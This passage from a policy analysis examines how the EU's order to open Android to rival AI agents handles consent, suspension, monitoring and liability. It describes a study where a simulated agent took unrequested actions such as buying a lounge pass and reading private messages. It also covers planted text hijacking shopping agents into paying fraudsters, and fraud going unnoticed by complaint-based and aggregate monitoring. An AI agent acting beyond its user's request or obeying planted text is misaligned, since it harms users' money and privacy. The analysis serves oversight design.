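The competition objection is that rivals could perform no better than a component their competitor builds. If a grocery order takes 20 requests and the trusted agent handles each correctly 99% of the time, the agent would complete only 82% of orders without an error, however good the shopping firm's own model was. If Apple's assistant had a direct route that handled each request correctly 99.9% of the time, it would complete 98%. Apple could also see what rivals' customers ask for, unless something prevented it. Apple says developers would still compete on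 the quality of their AI, their expertise and the user's experience. That may be true of an agent that gives tax advice, but it is less true of one that sells because it operates apps well.

A trusted agent could in principle meet the requirement that rivals' access be "equally effective", because the Android order leaves the technical form open. The simplest way to prove equality would be for the host's own assistant to send all its requests through the same trusted agent. The host would then suffer the same delays and misreadings as its rivals. The host would also have to support uses it had not thought of, which, as Apple reads the law, it does not have to do.

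Timing was another difficulty. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the company offered to launch Siri AI, its new assistant, in the EU while introducing the trusted agent gradually over 18 months. Siri AI could have built a lead over its rivals in that time. According to Apple, the Commission refused, and Apple then withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Android order gave Google about a year to open functions that Gemini was already using. The refusal looks a little strict by comparison, but Apple was asking to launch new functions ahead of everyone else.

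Apple's proposed Trusted System Agent is also hard to judge because nobody can test it. It has not been built, according to the headline of an August Pixel Envy post about a Financial Times report, *Apple's 'Trusted System Agent' Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built*. Pixel Envy's earlier post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's security argument a little hollow because Siri AI is still coming to Macs in the EU, and Macs give outside software far more freedom. The comparison weakens Apple's case but does not settle it. The Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system under the DMA, so launching Siri AI there does not oblige Apple to open anything to rivals.

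### What users approve

The Commission relies heavily on user consent, especially for access to ambient data, which requires no certification. The order also forbids unnecessarily cumbersome settings and additional friction, which limits how often and how strongly Google can warn people.

Apple argues that user consent is not an adequate safeguard, and compares relying on it to letting drivers decide whether their cars should have brakes. It says a consent screen that fully explained continuous access to the microphone and control of other apps would be too long to read, and it expects the Commission would reject such a screen as friction. A short one "merely shifts the blame" to whoever tapped "Allow". Apple also points out that people other than the user are at risk, since an agent with access to someone's messages can be used to defraud their friends.

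Apple's main evidence is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 205 Americans decided what data an imagined assistant could share. A quarter of the questions included data the task didn't need. Nine in ten participants shared unneeded data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, even though every question came with a warning that the agent might collect too much. Apple's summary includes the nine-in-ten figure but omits the 15.4%.

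Misunderstanding explains much of the oversharing. Participants shared data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, but they still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. They were more careful with sensitive information, and withheld their social security number in almost half of cases, sometimes even when the task required it. A clearer prompt might therefore help people who misunderstand what a task needs, but not those who see that a request is excessive and agree anyway.

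Yan's August 2026 experiment tested actions as well as data. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18 | 60% |
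| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10 | 54% |
| Rules the user had set in advance | 11 | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. This postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they usually said yes. Of those who saw a prompt for the lounge pass, 61% approved it, compared with 32% of the people who had to approve each action individually. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

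The automated reviewer worked well, referring all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals were probably sensible. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which a real user might welcome. The participants also had no real money at stake. The comparison between groups is less reliable than the overall approval rate because the later recruits all went into the group that wrote rules. However, participants supervised the agent for only about two minutes, and someone who has approved five grocery orders a day for six months will probably look less closely.

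Software could answer some of the prompts instead. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted people's decisions about data with 85% accuracy. But it learned from people's choices, so it would also learn their tendency to overshare.

These approval rates make consent a weak substitute for vetting. If users approved fraudulent payments as often as people approved the reviewer's referrals, confirmation would stop just over half of those payments. The certifier would still need about 1.4 million clean runs to show that fewer than one task in a million ends in a payment to a fraudster, compared with 3 million without confirmation. A payment to an unknown shop might alarm more people than a lounge pass did, though an attacker would try to make the shop look familiar. Confining the agent to the supermarket's app protects the user better, because only the supermarket can charge the card saved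 there, whatever the user approves. The supermarket would still have to stop agents from buying gift cards.

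## Suspension, appeal and liability after an agent is admitted

Some certified agents will still do harm, because tests miss rare failures and users approve things they shouldn't. The agent then has to be stopped and its users compensated. The Android order lets Google stop the agent but leaves compensation to other laws, most of which predate AI agents.

### The power to suspend

Under paragraph 131 of the measures, Google may temporarily cut a certified agent off from the restricted features. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google needs a "consistent body of evidence" that the agent has been engaging in practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. The words "can cause" mean that Google doesn't have to wait until a user is harmed. For example, if Google noticed the shopping agent filling baskets with gift cards that nobody had asked for, it could suspend the agent's access before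 anyone paid.

The word "practices" fits a dishonest provider better than a hijacked agent. If text planted by a stranger made the agent buy the gift cards, the provider could argue that it had engaged in no practice. The clause also fits slow harm badly, because an agent that steers people towards slightly more expensive brands for a year does nothing severe or immediate. Google would have to withdraw the agent's certificate instead.

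Ribera Martínez objects that the order sets no standard of proof. "Consistent" could mean evidence that would convince a neutral reader, or merely evidence that fits Google's account. Ten complaints and an odd pattern of payments may be consistent with fraud by the shopping firm, but also with a fault in the supermarket's app. The clause she quotes also sets no time limit and does not require Google to hear the firm's side first.

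The suspension power covers only the restricted features. Apple had complained that the April draft gave Google no way to block a known bad actor from Google's on-device models. The July text doesn't clearly fix this, because neither those models nor ambient data require certification. A company that Google suspended for misusing people's messages might therefore keep its live microphone feed, unless Google could remove the whole app as malware or justify cutting the feed under the integrity exception.

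### A week too late or a week for nothing

Suppose a bad update makes the shopping agent send €50 to a fraudster in one of every 10,000 tasks. With ten million tasks a day, that is 1,000 payments and €50,000 a day. If Google takes a week to stop the agent, users lose €350,000.

Suppose instead that the update is fine and Google mistakenly suspends the agent for a week. If every task depends on the restricted features and earns the firm half a cent, the firm also loses €350,000. But if a tenth of its 2 million users switch to Gemini for good, it loses about €1.8 million more over the following year. Most of the firm's loss then comes after the suspension ends, and winning an appeal three months later would not bring those users back.

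Google can use these figures to work out how sure it should be before suspending an agent. Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful, H the users' loss from a week's delay, and W the firm's loss from a wrongful suspension. Suspending does less expected harm than waiting if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, that is, if p exceeds W/(W + H). With W at about €2.2 million and H at €350,000, Google should be at least 86% sure. If the agent paid the fraudster in one task in 1,000, H would be €3.5 million and 38% would be enough. The certification terms could therefore require stronger evidence when the suspected harm is smaller.

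Google does not bear the firm's loss and may gain some of its customers, so it has a reason to suspend on weaker evidence than this. A milder measure would reduce the conflict. If Google blocked only the agent's payments, users could complete the checkout by hand while the firm investigated. Google could also make the firm return to the last version of the agent that passed testing.

### False alarms and slow removals

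Ribera Martínez compares the power to Google Play Protect, which can disable apps remotely and, she writes, has a documented record of false positives. Public figures on the rate are scarce, but some cases are well known. In October 2023, Play Protect wrongly labelled Samsung's Messages and Wallet apps as harmful. Google corrected the error, which was surely an accident, since Samsung is its most important phone-making partner. The shopping firm would have more trouble getting someone at Google to listen.

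The same mistake affected Google's own software in the same month, when some Huawei phones warned their owners that the Google app was malware. App stores also remove apps by mistake. In January 2021 Google suspended Element, a messaging app, from Google Play over abusive content that other people had posted, then restored it about a day later and apologised. More recently, Google has admitted to wrongly locking people out of their accounts. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* describes a text-message fix for lengthy lockouts from Gmail, Photos and Drive.

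Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if harmful agents are rare. Suppose Google checks 100 certified agents every week, and one of them turns harmful during the year. A monitor that wrongly flags a safe agent 1% of the time would raise about 52 false alarms in the year's 5,200 checks, and at most one real alarm. If every alarm led to automatic suspension, safe agents would be suspended about 52 times a year. If human reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms, two or three safe agents a year would still lose access.

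Past cases suggest that platforms take longer to notice a problem than to shut it off. In March 2011 Google removed more than 50 infected apps from its store within minutes of learning about them, though it took another four days to announce that it was deleting them from phones. In March 2023 it suspended the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo over malware in versions distributed outside its store, about three weeks after researchers had described the malicious code without naming the app. Android could cut off an agent's screen access faster than it can delete an app, but someone would still have to find evidence of a problem first.

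### Withdrawal and the appeal body

Ribera Martínez reads paragraph 134 to mean that Google can also revoke any certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. The shopping firm would then appeal its competitor's decision to people its competitor had chosen. They might still be fair, but that depends on who pays them, whether Google can replace them and whether their rulings bind it. She mentions the appeal in connection with approvals and revocations, so it may not be available for temporary suspensions, where a few days matter most.

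EU law already offers a more independent model for disputes about removed apps. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, an app store must give a developer reasons for removing an app, and the developer can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the body's fees if the developer wins. The platform does not appoint the people who decide the dispute, but it can ignore their decision, which is a serious weakness.

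The certification terms could, for example, make a suspension lapse after three days unless an independent reviewer had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. Google could still act at once in an emergency. A wrongful suspension of the shopping agent would cost €150,000 in fees instead of €350,000, and would probably drive away fewer users.

Without such a rule, the firm could complain to the Commission or ask a national court to restore its access. A court can sometimes grant an urgent order within days or weeks. The Commission is likely to be slower, since its interim order on WhatsApp came six months after it opened the case.

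If users can bypass certification, as Kleidermacher and Liderman say, a suspended agent might also return that way. Suspending an agent for fraud would achieve little if the fraudster could tell users which setting to change.

### Incident reports and logs

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a software maker to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users. Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline, which helps those firms but may delay the first warning.

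A successful prompt injection attack probably counts as an exploited flaw, but a mistake or a bias towards sponsored brands does not, because no attacker is involved. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to Google or the certifier. The certification terms would therefore have to require providers to report serious mistakes as well, and to send all their reports to whoever can suspend the agent.

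Complaints alone reveal a problem slowly. Suppose users normally make 100 complaints a day, or one per 100,000 tasks, and one in 50 victims of the fraudulent payments complains. The 1,000 fraudulent payments a day would add 20 complaints. The normal daily total varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), so 120 complaints could be mistaken for normal variation. After four days, there would be 80 extra complaints against a normal variation of 20, which is hard to miss, but the agent would already have made 4,000 fraudulent payments.

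A log helps investigators work out what happened if it records the agent's version, the user's request, each action and any confirmation the user gave. At 200 bytes per action, an agent that performs five tasks of 40 steps a day would generate about 3.6 megabytes in 90 days, which any phone can store. Saving a 100-kilobyte screenshot for each action would take about 1.8 gigabytes over the same period, and would preserve every private message shown on those screens.

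The log also has to separate the agent's actions from the user's. When a €200 gift card appears on a bill, the user may blame the agent for something she bought herself, or the firm may blame her for something its agent bought. Android can record which of them acted, because the agent's taps come through Computer Control and the user's come from the touchscreen. The supermarket sees only an order from the customer's account unless Android labels the order as the agent's. A label would help the supermarket trace bad orders but would also make agents easier to block.

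### The privacy cost of watching a rival's agent

Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google should control suspensions partly because it has system-level telemetry. If that data covered rival agents in detail, Google could learn which shops their customers use, which tasks those customers repeat and where the agents get stuck, all of which would be useful to Gemini's developers.

The DMA prohibits gatekeepers from competing with business users by using the non-public data those businesses generate on their platforms. Outsiders can hardly check whether a company obeys that rule internally. The Commission had already investigated Amazon's use of data from independent sellers, and in December 2022 Amazon promised not to use such data in its own retail business, without admitting that it had broken the law.

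Users also lose some privacy. Someone who chose the shopping agent because she distrusts Google's data practices would not want Google to record what the agent buys for her.

Google could do some monitoring without seeing individual tasks. Phones could keep the detailed log and send only totals for each version of the agent, such as how many blocked actions it attempted. The totals would reveal an agent that suddenly tried to open thousands of banking apps, but 1,000 fraudulent payments could go unnoticed among millions of ordinary ones. To find those, phones would also have to report payments to recipients that few people had paid before. This would reduce privacy, but much less than sending Google the shopping lists would. An independent body could receive the reports and alert Google only when something looked wrong.

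### What the agent provider owes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) explains that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. The shopping firm is therefore a manufacturer too, so Apple's claim that rivals "bear little responsibility if things go wrong" is too sweeping.

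But Apple has a point about the harm agents are most likely to do. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or violations of privacy.

| Harm from the shopping agent | Main route to compensation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the wrong medicine, and someone falls ill | Product liability | Proving that the agent was defective |
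| Deletes family photos | Product liability | Putting a value on the photos |
| Pays a fraudster | Refund from the bank, or a claim under national law | Deciding whether the user authorised the payment |
| Sends a prescription to a stranger | Data protection claim | Proving the damage and who was responsible for the data |

Banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. A bank could argue that a customer who saved her card and told an agent to shop had authorised whatever it bought. If the bank won, she would have to sue the firm under national contract or negligence law, which is rarely worthwhile for a €50 loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

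The new directive is fairly strict where it applies. The firm cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who planted the text. It can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, but prompt injection is well known in the industry, even if nobody can fully prevent it. The firm also remains responsible for defects introduced by its later updates. Courts can order it to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the agent was defective if it refuses. A firm that kept no logs would have little to disclose, which is another reason for the certification terms to require them.

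A small firm may also be unable to pay. For this reason, the EU's banking rules require companies that start payments from customers' accounts to hold insurance or a comparable guarantee. Google might want the same from agent providers, but it is unclear whether compulsory insurance would count as one of the commercial requirements the European Commission rules out.

### What a certifier owes

The directive does not make certifiers liable, so a user who relied on a careless certificate would have to seek compensation under national law, where the outcome is uncertain. For example, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone after the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, though it had to act on signs of a problem,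 and left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim that year, while an appeals court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

A certifier of agents could face the same split between countries. If it risked large claims for approving a bad agent and none for refusing a good one, it would also tend to refuse doubtful cases. A scheme could offset this by letting providers recover losses caused by a careless refusal.

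### What remains unsettled about the host

Users may well prefer to sue Google, because it can pay. They could argue that the phone's operating system was defective. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that courts judging a product must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people connect to it. Google knows that outside agents will operate apps and that planted text can hijack those agents. If Android let a hijacked agent erase a user's photos without asking the user, a court might find that Android lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

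Google would answer that the Commission had ordered it to open Android, and the directive excuses defects that result from complying with legal requirements. But the order leaves the technical design to Google, and the Commission says the gatekeeper is responsible for protecting the system's integrity. Google would probably have to show that no safer design, such as one that required confirmation before erasing files, would have complied with the order.

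Users could also try to hold a phone's manufacturer, or Google as the maker of its operating system, liable for a defective agent as a connected component. The claim would depend on whether the connection was under the manufacturer's control, which includes authorising or consenting to it. Under the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. Certifying a particular agent looks more like consent, but Google would be legally required to do it, and an outside certifier might have approved the agent against Google's wishes. No court has yet decided such a case.

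If certification counts as consent, Google would take on more liability by vetting agents more closely. Google also wants to keep the final say over certificates, which a court might treat as control.

The power to suspend creates a similar risk. If Google had good evidence against the shopping agent and waited a week to suspend it, users could claim Google was negligent, though national courts differ on when a company must protect people from someone else's product. If Google suspended the agent without good evidence, the firm could seek damages for a breach of the DMA. The firm's €2.2 million claim would be large enough to justify suing alone, while 7,000 users who had each lost €50 would need to sue together.
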